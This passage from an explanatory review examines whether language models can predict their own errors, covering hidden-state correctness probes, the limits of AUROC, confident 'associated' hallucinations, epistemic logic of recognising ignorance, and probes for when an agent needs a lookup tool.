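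The rules need a signal about the question rather than the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model. They read the hidden state after the question but before the answer, and looked for latents whose activation differed between right and wrong answers. The best latent predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. It is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

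Recognition signals are more useful for the search rule, because an unfamiliar name is a good reason to search. They also partly meet the recognition rule, since the model computes them itself and they can influence whether it refuses. But not recognising a company is different from not knowing its founding year, and a search can supply the year without making the company familiar. A language model computes each hidden state only from the text up to that token, so a registry entry that arrives later can't change the signal at the company's first mention. The signal may change at a later mention, but the company could still look unfamiliar there and trigger another search.

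## Forecasting a correct answer before it is given

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), an early forecast of whether a model would answer correctly. Other researchers have studied how to judge statements that the model has already read. As Li, Ma and Wang (2026) recount in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell showed in 2023 that a small neural network can tell true statements from false ones by reading a language model's hidden states. According to Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues found in 2025 that such probes, when trained on one task, also work on similar tasks, such as another kind of factual recall, but fail on dissimilar ones.

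### A direction learned from trivia

The database agent has to decide whether to search before it writes a year, so it needs to forecast whether its answer will be correct. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether the hidden state at the last token of a question predicts if the model will answer correctly.

They gave each model tens of thousands of trivia questions and stored the hidden state at the end of each one. The model then gave its most likely answer, which the researchers marked right or wrong. The average hidden state for the questions it got right is a vector μ₊, and the average for the others is μ₋. The "in-advance correctness direction" is the difference between them, w = μ₊ − μ₋. A new question with hidden state h gets the score

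score(h) = (h − μ)·w ÷ ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with μ₊ = (3, 1) and μ₋ = (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0) and μ = (2, 1), and a question with h = (2.5, 7) scores 0.5. The 7 makes no difference, because the two averages don't differ in that number.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose this simple method to test whether a single direction is enough. The method needs little data. It found a robust direction from 160 questions, and it did as well with 2,560 as with nearly 50,000. The score ranks questions but is not a probability, so a developer would still have to calibrate it and choose a threshold for searching.

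The six models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B. In all of them, the early layers predicted poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. The researchers learned the direction from trivia questions, then tested it on other question sets without refitting. One set asks for the birth years of notable people, which is about the closest public test to asking for founding years.

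They compared the direction with the model's stated confidence and with a black-box classifier, which has no access to the model's hidden states. The classifier uses a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, to learn which trivia questions the tested model gets right. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Correctness direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
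|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models. The direction generally did better on new kinds of factual question, though by less than the paper claims. The paper's text reports a lead of 10 to 22 points over the better alternative on birth years, but its results show 6 to 12. However, Llama 70B's stated confidence predicted its success on simple sums better than the direction did (0.913 against 0.835), and the text classifier beat the direction for Qwen on Olympic medals.

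Stated confidence was easy to beat here because several of these models gave numbers that were almost uninformative. Newer models can do much better on trivia, as Meyer and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 5, so the direction may not outperform their stated confidence. It is also unclear why the text classifier's performance collapsed on new questions. The classifier may lack information that the hidden state contains, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude, or it may have overfitted to trivia, because it has thousands of adjustable weights while the direction is computed from only two averages.

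Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions. These questions had the lowest scores, below even those the models answered incorrectly. This is partly because the method counted such replies as wrong answers, but the remaining difference suggests that the score tracks the model's confidence.

The extreme scores for Mistral 7B fit this reading. The model had very high scores for Darwin, Einstein and A. A. Milne. It was right about the first two but wrote 1892 instead of 1882 for Milne. It also had a high score for the painter Kazimir Malevich, where its answer of 1961 was marked wrong because the answer key lists 1962. Malevich died in 1935, so the listed answer is wrong too. Errors like this limit how good a probe can be, because its labels come from the answer key.

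### Where the direction stops working

The trivia direction was close to useless on school maths problems, and more training questions didn't help. Directions learned from the narrower datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, so a question's score along one is a poor guide to its score along another. The directions for cities and birth years were an exception. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar pattern in hidden states read after a candidate answer. In two of their three models, the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles.

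A probe can predict whether a model will answer a maths problem correctly if it is trained on maths problems. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the model's hidden state before it wrote anything. For three Qwen2.5 models, the average AUROC on maths problems was between 0.68 and 0.85. The problem is therefore that probes fail to transfer to other kinds of question, and a developer who wants forecasts for questions about founding years should train the probe on those questions or very similar ones.

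Longer reasoning makes the forecast harder. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning level of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76, so the hidden state still held some of the information that the linear probe missed. An agent that reasons at length before it writes a year may therefore need a probe that reads a later hidden state.

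### Code that does not exist yet

Programming is a convenient test because unit tests can check whether an answer is correct. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench to Qwen3-4B. The model's first attempt passed the tests on about 40 per cent of the tasks. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which tasks the model would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881.

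Prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, so the probe might partly have measured length. To remove this influence, Di Cicco used linear regression to predict each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers from the prompt's token count, then subtracted the predictions. For example, if a number tended to rise by 0.01 per token, he would subtract 3 more from it for a prompt that was 300 tokens longer. He fitted the regressions on the training tasks only and applied them to the test tasks. A probe on the adjusted hidden states still had an AUROC of 0.842.

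This rules out a linear effect of length, but length is a poor stand-in for difficulty. The tasks were graded from easy to hard, but Di Cicco did not check how well those grades predict success. Lugoloobi and colleagues used a stronger control on the same benchmark, a classifier based only on which words appear in the task. For two Qwen2.5-Coder models, the classifier scored 0.86 and 0.84, compared with 0.91 and 0.90 for the probe. For a small reasoning model, the classifier scored 0.83 and the probe 0.81. These figures are for different models and count a task as solved if any of five attempts passes, so they can't be compared directly with Di Cicco's. But they suggest that a task's wording predicts success much better than its length does, and that 0.657 is too low a score to test a probe against.

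### Ranking questions by difficulty

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) shows why a high AUROC is so easy to get. The two answers in each pair that AUROC compares come either from the same question or from different questions. If λ is the share of pairs from the same question, then

AUROC = λ × AUROC(within questions) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between questions).

A probe that uses only the question gives every answer to that question the same score, so its AUROC within questions is 0.5. Most studies collect one answer per question, which makes λ zero, so the reported AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks questions. Bulut predicted the success of 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from whether the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. Most problems had only one other attempt. This predictor uses the text of neither the problem nor the answer,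 yet its AUROC was 0.873.

This is less damaging to a knowledge requirement than it sounds, because a model's success rate on a question is a fact about that model. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) to estimate this rate, and a probe that recovered it exactly would be an excellent guide to when the agent should search. The problem comes from features that make whole groups of questions hard, which are a cruder measure of difficulty.

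Suppose the agent's list has 1,000 large listed companies and 1,000 small family firms, and it knows the founding years of 950 large companies and 400 small firms. A probe that detects only company size gives all the large companies one score and all the small firms a lower one. A known year then gets a higher score than an unknown one in about 65 per cent of pairs, and the same score in about 33 per cent. With ties counting half, the AUROC is 0.81, higher than the correctness direction's average on trivia, although the probe has no information about any individual company beyond its size. If the agent writes the large companies' years without searching, 50 of the 1,000, or 5 per cent, are years it doesn't know. The only way to bring this down to 1 per cent by changing the threshold is to make the agent search for every company. On a list of large companies only, the same probe's AUROC would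 be 0.5.

Real probes do better than this in at least one respect. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition maths problems with difficulty ratings based on the results of secondary-school students. The hidden states predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. But at every reasoning level, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results forecast its failures better than the human ratings did. Hidden states therefore contain some information about what is hard for a language model rather than for people, though the comparison can't show whether that information is specific to this model or applies to all language models.

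### Two answers to the same question

When a probe compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, difficulty is the same for both. The question alone can't separate the two answers, so the probe needs some of the model's reasoning as input. Kirin (2026) made this comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* using Ouro-RLTT, a "looped" model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The questions were synthetic logic puzzles in which the model had to label a statement true, false or unknown.

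In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. When Kirin checked one set of puzzles, 56 per cent of the usable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of forecasting one. The new test gives the probe only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and leaves out answers that state a conclusion within them. On this test the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong, so the probe's exact AUROC is uncertain.

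Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and gave the baseline facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline now reached 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and the two together 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline with a 95 per cent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin also told the baseline which option was correct, because the hidden states already contain that information after 48 tokens, but nobody would have it for a new question.

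In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the baseline. A classifier that only counts words in the same 48 tokens got 75 per cent, so the probe may not be detecting anything about the particular attempt beyond its wording. The probe did well on pairs where the wrong answer came sooner than the right one (76 per cent) but no better than chance on the others (52 per cent), so it may mostly detect how soon an answer comes. It got 53 per cent on school maths and 57 per cent on a sister model, both compatible with guessing.

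Bulut's results on maths are even weaker. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe on another model had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, but 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached only 0.556.

For founding years, the lack of a within-question signal matters little. If the agent wavers between 1985 and 1987, such a signal would show which sampled answer happens to be right, but getting the year right by luck doesn't mean the agent knows it. The signal would be useful for the write rule if the agent reasons at length before answering, because one line of reasoning may recover the year while another leads to a wrong one.

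### What the hidden state adds to the text

A fairer way to judge a probe is to measure how much it improves on everything visible without it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built a set of 784 questions for this purpose. They cover well-known facts, events after the model's training data ended, and obscure older facts, such as who won the Oscar for best actor in 1968. Without the obscure facts, a probe could do well simply by detecting that a question mentions a recent year.

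Kazei compared each probe with the best of four classifiers given only the question and its category. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe on the hidden state before the first answer token was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier at predicting whether the answer would be correct across all questions. It was 3.0 points more accurate on the older facts and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure facts. All three differences were within the normal variation between test runs.

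This near-zero result doesn't hold for every small model. On the public factual question sets PopQA and TriviaQA, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B added 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's gain remained when Kazei excluded the questions Llama refused to answer. Size doesn't explain the gap, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama's training that taught it to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. If so, developers could train a model so that its ignorance is easier to detect, but the two model families differ in many other ways and nobody has isolated the cause.

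The hidden state adds less once the model has written its answer. Li and colleagues tested two models on cybersecurity questions against a deliberately strong baseline that combined the answer, its length and format, the prompt, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples.

| Task | Model | Hidden states alone | Baseline | Baseline and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
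| Recalling identifiers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 |

An AUROC of 0.944 is high, but the gain here is only 0.002. There was little room for improvement, partly because of how the researchers defined an error. The models had to recall catalogue numbers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong only if it contained a number that doesn't exist. For Qwen, a classifier given only the numbers reached 0.983. The multiple-choice gains are more informative, but Llama's fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline also included the model's full explanation.

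*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a stronger version of this result. When models answered freely, ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did. Approximate rules for marking answers also created probe signals unrelated to correctness. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) makes the same argument about the question's text. It finds that the model's own awareness contributes much less to hallucination prediction once cues in the question are controlled for.

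These comparisons with finished answers only partly apply to the search rule. Before the agent has drafted a year, there is no answer to examine, so the only alternatives to a probe are the question's text and the agent's stated confidence. Once the agent has a draft, a developer can first check signals that take little compute, such as token probabilities, and add a probe only if it catches errors they miss.

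### Correctness depends on the world

Kazei gives a reason to expect little from correctness probes. The hidden state that produces a refusal has to contain the decision to refuse in some form. Correctness depends on the world as well as the model's output, and a model need not represent it. Consistent with this, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B were 7.4 points better than the text at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Pushing the hidden state along the refusal direction changed how the model began its answer, while pushing it along the correctness direction had no comparable effect.

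Agent B's hidden state would be the same whether the company started in 1987 or in 1991, so every probe, however complex, would give the agent's answer the same score either way.

A probe can therefore predict correctness only from something inside the model that tends to correlate with it, such as strong recall of a fact that appeared often in training. The strength of this correlation depends on the training text and the mix of questions. If a popular website had the wrong founding year for a thousand companies, the model might recall those years as strongly as correct ones. The probe's scores would then stay high even though the answers were wrong.

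The argument is weaker when the prompt contains everything that settles the answer. Villuri and colleagues asked a very small Qwen3 model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered yes every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, far better than classifiers that used only the text. Validity depends only on the prompt, so the network could compute it even though its answers didn't show it. Most of the information even reached the model's final preference for "yes" over "no", but that preference was tilted too far towards "yes". Correcting the tilt with one number raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

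Once the agent has found a registry entry, the database task becomes more like this one. Whether the year it is about to write matches the entry depends only on the prompt, so a probe could in principle detect a mismatch however often the company appeared in the training data. Whether the registry itself is right still depends on facts outside the prompt.

### Whose difficulty the probe reads

Researchers can test whether a forecast reflects a model's own knowledge by trying to make the same forecast from a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict each model's correctness from its own hidden states or from another model's. If Llama's hidden states predict Qwen's errors as well as Qwen's own do, the probe is probably detecting something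 about the question.

On the full sets of questions, a model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage over another model's. But this wasn't a good test, because both models were right or both were wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also compared them on just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own hidden states did better in all nine comparisons on factual questions but had no advantage in maths.

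The factual advantage is real but small. When the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, probes on the smaller models' own states led by 0.03 to 0.08 AUROC on trivia, even at the best layer. The reported figures imply that these self-reading probes scored only about 0.53 to 0.59 AUROC on the disputed questions, where guessing would score 0.5. Such questions are hard to forecast by any method because they are often at the edge of what a model knows, but they are also the ones that show how models differ in knowledge. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found a small gap between the P(IK) scores of two differently trained models, which is also consistent with a small advantage.

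These probes, then, mostly detect that a type of question is hard. On factual questions, they also modestly reflect what the particular model knows, but nobody has yet shown this for maths with this test. How much the difference between question difficulty and the model's own knowledge matters depends on which rule the probe is supposed to support.

The search rule can largely work with a probe that only detects differences between groups of companies. If small family firms are hard for every model, an agent that searches for all of them will catch most of the years it doesn't know, though it will also run some needless searches. This works as long as the mix of companies stays close to the one the developer tested, because a probe that relies on group differences fails without warning when the list contains only one group.

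The 50 unknown years among the large companies showed that the write rule cannot reach an error rate of 1 per cent unless the probe can tell companies of the same kind apart. A developer should therefore measure AUROC separately for each kind of company and count the unknown years above the threshold in each.

The difference matters most for the recognition rule, which requires the agent to recognise that it does not know the year. If agents A and B receive the same prompt about a company, a score that depends only on the prompt is the same for both, even if A knows the year and B is guessing. The score must differ between them to count as evidence about what each agent knows. A developer can test this by training a second probe on another model's hidden states and comparing the two probes on companies that only one of the models gets right.

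## Confident errors that look like knowledge inside the model

Correctness probes rely on an internal difference between recalling an answer and making one up, but recall can also produce a wrong answer. Suppose a company was founded in 1971 and went public in 1987, and the agent's training text mentions the second date far more often than the first. The agent may give 1987 as the founding year and show every internal sign of knowing the answer.

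*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares errors of this kind with plain guesses. It calls a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the model relied on a learned association with the subject of the question, and an unassociated hallucination if it did not. Its example of an associated hallucination is that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. For an unassociated hallucination, the paper imagines a model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland. The paper also says that the Chicago association can lead to the correct answer that Obama studied there, but he taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere.

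### Blocking the subject's name

To label the errors, Cheang and colleagues tested how much each answer depended on the subject. Attention carries information about a person's name to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. The researchers blocked attention from the name's tokens and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. If P is the distribution before blocking, Q the distribution after it and M the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

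JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing, and it can be at most ln 2 (about 0.69). If an agent gives 1987 a probability of 0.9 and 1985 a probability of 0.1, and blocking the company's name makes them equally likely, the divergence is about 0.10. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was larger than the average for correct answers.

This threshold is strict enough that some correct answers fall below their own average. Some "unassociated" errors may therefore depend on the subject as much as ordinary recall does. A large shift shows only that the answer depends on the name, so a model that guesses a father's surname from his child's would pass the test without having stored any facts about the family.

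The 12,293 prompts asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16 per cent of its errors were associated. Mistral-7B gave a similar split.

In LLaMA's later layers, unassociated errors formed their own cluster, while associated errors overlapped with correct answers. On a standard measure of separation, which runs from −1 to 1, unassociated errors scored 0.40 against correct answers and associated errors scored 0.002. Cheang and colleagues suggest that recall moves each hidden state in a direction specific to its subject, whether or not the answer is right. When the model recalls little, the hidden state mostly reflects the wording of the prompt, which is the same for every subject.

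### What detectors and refusal training miss

The researchers then tested several signals on each kind of error separately. They trained the classifiers on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each. The table shows the AUROCs for LLaMA.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
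| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For Mistral, the hidden state at the last token scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed also worked much better on LLaMA's unassociated errors (0.84) than on its associated ones (0.62).

*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, the paper's first version, posted in October 2025, concluded that internal states do not encode truthfulness. The later version's conclusion is that these states "mainly" reflect recall, which fits the results better because 0.69 is clearly above chance.

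Refusal training had the same problem. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82 per cent of new questions of that kind. But it refused 28 per cent of the questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 per cent it refused of those it had answered correctly. Training it instead on questions that had led to associated errors raised its refusal rate on new questions of that kind to only 33 per cent.

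A person's popularity affects which kind of error a model makes about them. Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each person appears in training text. For the least popular people, 5 per cent of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1 per cent were associated errors and 94 per cent were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 per cent. The associated share of all errors therefore rose from about 1 per cent to 29 per cent. An agent that works mostly on famous companies will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them will look like knowledge inside the model.

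### Do associations cause the problem?

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether associations in the training text make errors hard to detect, which the labelling test can't show. They invented 20,000 people and trained small models on descriptions of some of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as city of birth, and otherwise the attribute was random. Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but most failed when it was 0.9. Models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also did so less often as ρ rose, and increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

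In this experiment, if ρ is 0.9, guessing from the surname is right for at least nine in ten new people, so high confidence can be well calibrated even though the model knows nothing about the person. Agent B, which guessed 1987 from a rough sense of when firms with such names start, is in the same position. An accurate estimate of the chance of being right therefore doesn't show whether an agent knows the answer.

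Larger models show a similar pattern. On factual questions, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 were more confident and more consistent when their answers often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the things named in the question. For two smaller open models, most detectors were barely better than chance on the questions where this overlap was strongest. This evidence is weaker than the surname experiment because these models' training data was not controlled.

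Other results suggest that hidden states are more useful than Cheang and colleagues found. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Because these answers never vary, semantic entropy performed near or below chance, with AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54. Probes reached 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when tested on a different one. The two studies define hard errors differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. Tan and colleagues also used varied trivia and science questions, where a probe can learn which topics are hard, while Cheang and colleagues used only four question templates.

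Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding hidden states from a second model that had read the first model's answer. This raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset. The method works because different models tend to make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, repeated only 9.6 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. But when a 72-billion-parameter model checked a 7-billion-parameter one, the best combination gave the smaller model's own hidden states no weight. In that case, the score measures how well the larger model's hidden states predict whether the answer is wrong, so it can't show whether the smaller model represented its own ignorance.

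The number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as models grew, while inconsistent errors fell sharply. If this trend holds for current models, uncertainty signals will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

### Knowing the facts and failing to use them

An agent can also be wrong about something that follows from facts it knows. It may give the correct founding years of two companies when asked about each, yet name the wrong one when asked which is older.

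Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One question asks whether Edward Witten or Albert Einstein is the theoretical physicist who gave a prestigious lecture and belonged to the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether each man had received the prize. They call these yes-or-no questions "probes", but they are unrelated to the classifiers that read hidden states.

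Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to think only briefly, chose the wrong scientist 699 times. In 424 of these cases, or 60.66 per cent, it had answered both yes-or-no questions correctly. Across eight combinations of model and thinking level, this share ranged from 36 to 80 per cent. Luck explains few of the 424 cases. One of the two correct answers is always "yes" and the other "no", so a model guessing blindly would get both wrong as often as both right. Claude got both wrong in only 9 of the 699.

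More thinking cut Claude's errors from 699 to 182. Giving it both scientists' profiles cut them from 699 to 5, even though it usually knew the decisive facts already. A search can therefore help an agent that already knows the facts, but an agent that searches only when it recognises that it doesn't know something would have no reason to search in these cases.

Fame does not explain these errors. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61 per cent of the questions, but every model did better on those than on the rest. This is compatible with the popularity results of Cheang and colleagues, who measured whether a model had anything to recall about a person, not whether it tended to choose the more famous of two people. Hu and colleagues suspect that associations between particular people and awards or institutions cause the errors, but they can't confirm this because they observed only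 the models' answers.

A change of wording can also make a model get a question wrong even when it has the knowledge to answer it. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model consistently answered correctly and looked for equivalent prompts that led it to a wrong answer. Between 9 and 43 per cent of these errors came with high certainty. To check that the knowledge was there, the researchers steered the models' hidden states. This corrected up to 22 per cent of the errors on known facts, but less than 8 per cent of those on facts the models had never answered correctly.

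Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, sorted the errors of Llama 3.1 8B by cause. On trivia, they attributed 47.6 per cent to wrong knowledge, where the model has learned something false, 37.4 per cent to missing knowledge and 11.2 per cent to misleading context. On the scientist questions, wrong knowledge accounted for 5.4 per cent, missing knowledge for 43 per cent and misleading context for 34.7 per cent. The sorting rules differed between datasets, so these shares are rough. Still, missing knowledge, the only one of these causes in which the agent has no answer to recall, accounted for less than half the errors in both datasets.

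Tong and colleagues also built a detector for misleading context. It finds the phrase in the question that most affects the choice between two answers, removes it, and repeats the analysis. If the original answer was wrong, removing the misleading phrase often makes the model switch to the right one. If the answer was right, removing its main support tends to leave neither answer clearly favored. On questions about scientists where the model had learned both facts, this detector had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.518 for semantic entropy. It needs two candidate answers and many extra passes through the model, so it is better suited to asking which of two companies is older than to asking when a company was founded.

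### Where negative introspection fails

The agent in the earlier example is sure that its company started in 1987, which was actually the year of its stock-exchange listing. This claim, p, is false, so the agent does not know p, but it believes that it does. Voorbraak's argument implies that such an agent cannot know that it does not know p, so ¬K p is true and K ¬K p is false.

Robert Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief shows exactly when this happens. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* sets out his assumptions and derives a formula from them. Here B p means "the agent believes p", in a strong sense close to certainty.

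1. Stalnaker assumes that an agent that believes p also believes that it knows p. Voorbraak's argument then applies to every belief, so B p implies ¬K ¬K p.
2. He also assumes that an agent that does not believe p knows that it does not believe it. Because knowledge requires belief, the agent can conclude that it does not know p. So ¬B p implies K ¬K p.

Together these give

B p ↔ ¬K ¬K p.

An agent therefore fails to recognise that it does not know p exactly when it believes p but does not know p. Every false belief is such a case, because nobody can know something false. A confident guess that happens to be right, like agent B's, is also such a case.

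The assumption that an agent always knows what it believes is a strong one for a language model. If it is false, an agent may also fail to notice its ignorance in cases that don't involve false beliefs. The argument about false belief doesn't depend on this assumption, so confident errors remain a problem whether or not it is true.

The textbook *Logic 2* discusses a weaker principle, which requires an agent to recognise its ignorance only of true statements. This allows for false beliefs but does not help with the database. The true statement is "the company started in 1971", and an agent convinced that the year was 1987 can easily know that it does not know this, while still believing that it knows the founding year. The recognition rule must therefore keep its original form, which requires the agent to know that there is no year it knows to be the founding year.

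The failure is simpler to describe in terms of algorithmic knowledge. The agent's test detects recall and returns "Yes" for 1987, so X p is true although K p is false. The test is unsound for exactly the errors that are most important for the rule to catch.

### Which errors the rule would stop

The refusal results give a rough idea of how much a rule about recognised ignorance could achieve. Suppose an agent searches whenever LLaMA, after training on unassociated errors, would have refused. Suppose also that it gets 1,000 questions with the mix of outcomes that Cheang and colleagues found for the most popular people, and that the overall refusal rates apply to these questions.

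| | Without a search | Sent to search | Written without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 520 | 153 | 367 |
| Associated errors | 140 | 39 | 101 |
| Unassociated errors | 340 | 279 | 61 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 48% | | 31% |

The rule stops most unassociated errors, so the share of remaining errors that are associated rises from 29 to 62 per cent. Even a detector that caught every unassociated error and raised no false alarms would leave 140 wrong answers out of 660, or 21 per cent. Current models make far fewer errors than LLaMA-3-8B, so these percentages don't apply to them. But making the same test more accurate would not remove the limit, which comes from the kind of error the test detects.

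The effect of the rule depends on why the agent is wrong:

| Why the agent is wrong | Does it recognise that it does not know? | Would the rule stop the error? |
|---|---|---|
| It recalls nothing useful, and its guesses vary. | Often | Usually |
| It recalls a year linked to the company for another reason. | Rarely | Mostly not |
| It learned a false founding year from its training text. | Rarely | Mostly not |
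| It knows both founding years but names the wrong company as older. | There is no missing fact to recognise. | No |

In the last case, an agent that knows both years also knows which company is older under the ideal operator K, because K includes everything that follows from what the agent knows. The agent so satisfies the search and recognition rules without doing anything, but it still breaks the write rule because it writes something false, which it cannot know.

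To stop the other three kinds of error, the agent needs a check that runs even when it seems to know the answer. On the scientist questions, Hu and colleagues found that comparing the model's answer with both scientists' full profiles detected errors with an AUROC of 0.987, while the best detector without outside evidence reached 0.657. The equivalent for the database agent is to check every year against the registry before writing it, even when it is sure.

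## Probes for whether an agent needs a tool

Checking every founding year against the registry would stop confident errors, but it would take 2,000 searches for 2,000 companies, even if the agent knows most of the years. To make tool use more selective, several research groups have trained probes to predict tool necessity, which is whether a given model would fail a given task without a tool. Most of these probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model starts its reply. The reply then begins with either a tool call or an answer, so researchers can compare what the hidden state contains with what the agent does next.

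### Labels from answers without tools

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 environments. Each environment is a type of task with its own simulated tools. Together they cover three reasons for needing a tool:

- The agent may be unable to compute the answer. It can add 20 and 20, but it can't reliably multiply two twelve-digit numbers.
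- The agent may not know the answer, such as the capital of a country or the rules of a game.
- The agent may know a procedure but slip while carrying it out, for example when it traces a program through 20 rounds of a loop.

One environment closely resembles the database task. The agent must give the year of a historical event and can look it up with a tool. An easy question is about the first Moon landing and a medium one is about the Treaty of Tordesillas. A hard one is about the "Accord of Velmorath", which the researchers invented, so its year exists only in the tool's database.

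Sun and colleagues labelled the tasks by having each model answer without tools. They labelled a task as needing a tool only if the model answered wrongly, so the labels differ between models. Without tools, Qwen3-1.7B solved 37 per cent of the easy test tasks and Qwen3-32B solved 83 per cent. A lucky guess counts as a right answer, so under this method agent B would be labelled as not needing to search for the founding year.

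The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, concatenated across all layers. The researchers trained it on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models, and still at least 0.81 when it was trained on only 90 tasks.

### Turning the verdict into an opening sentence

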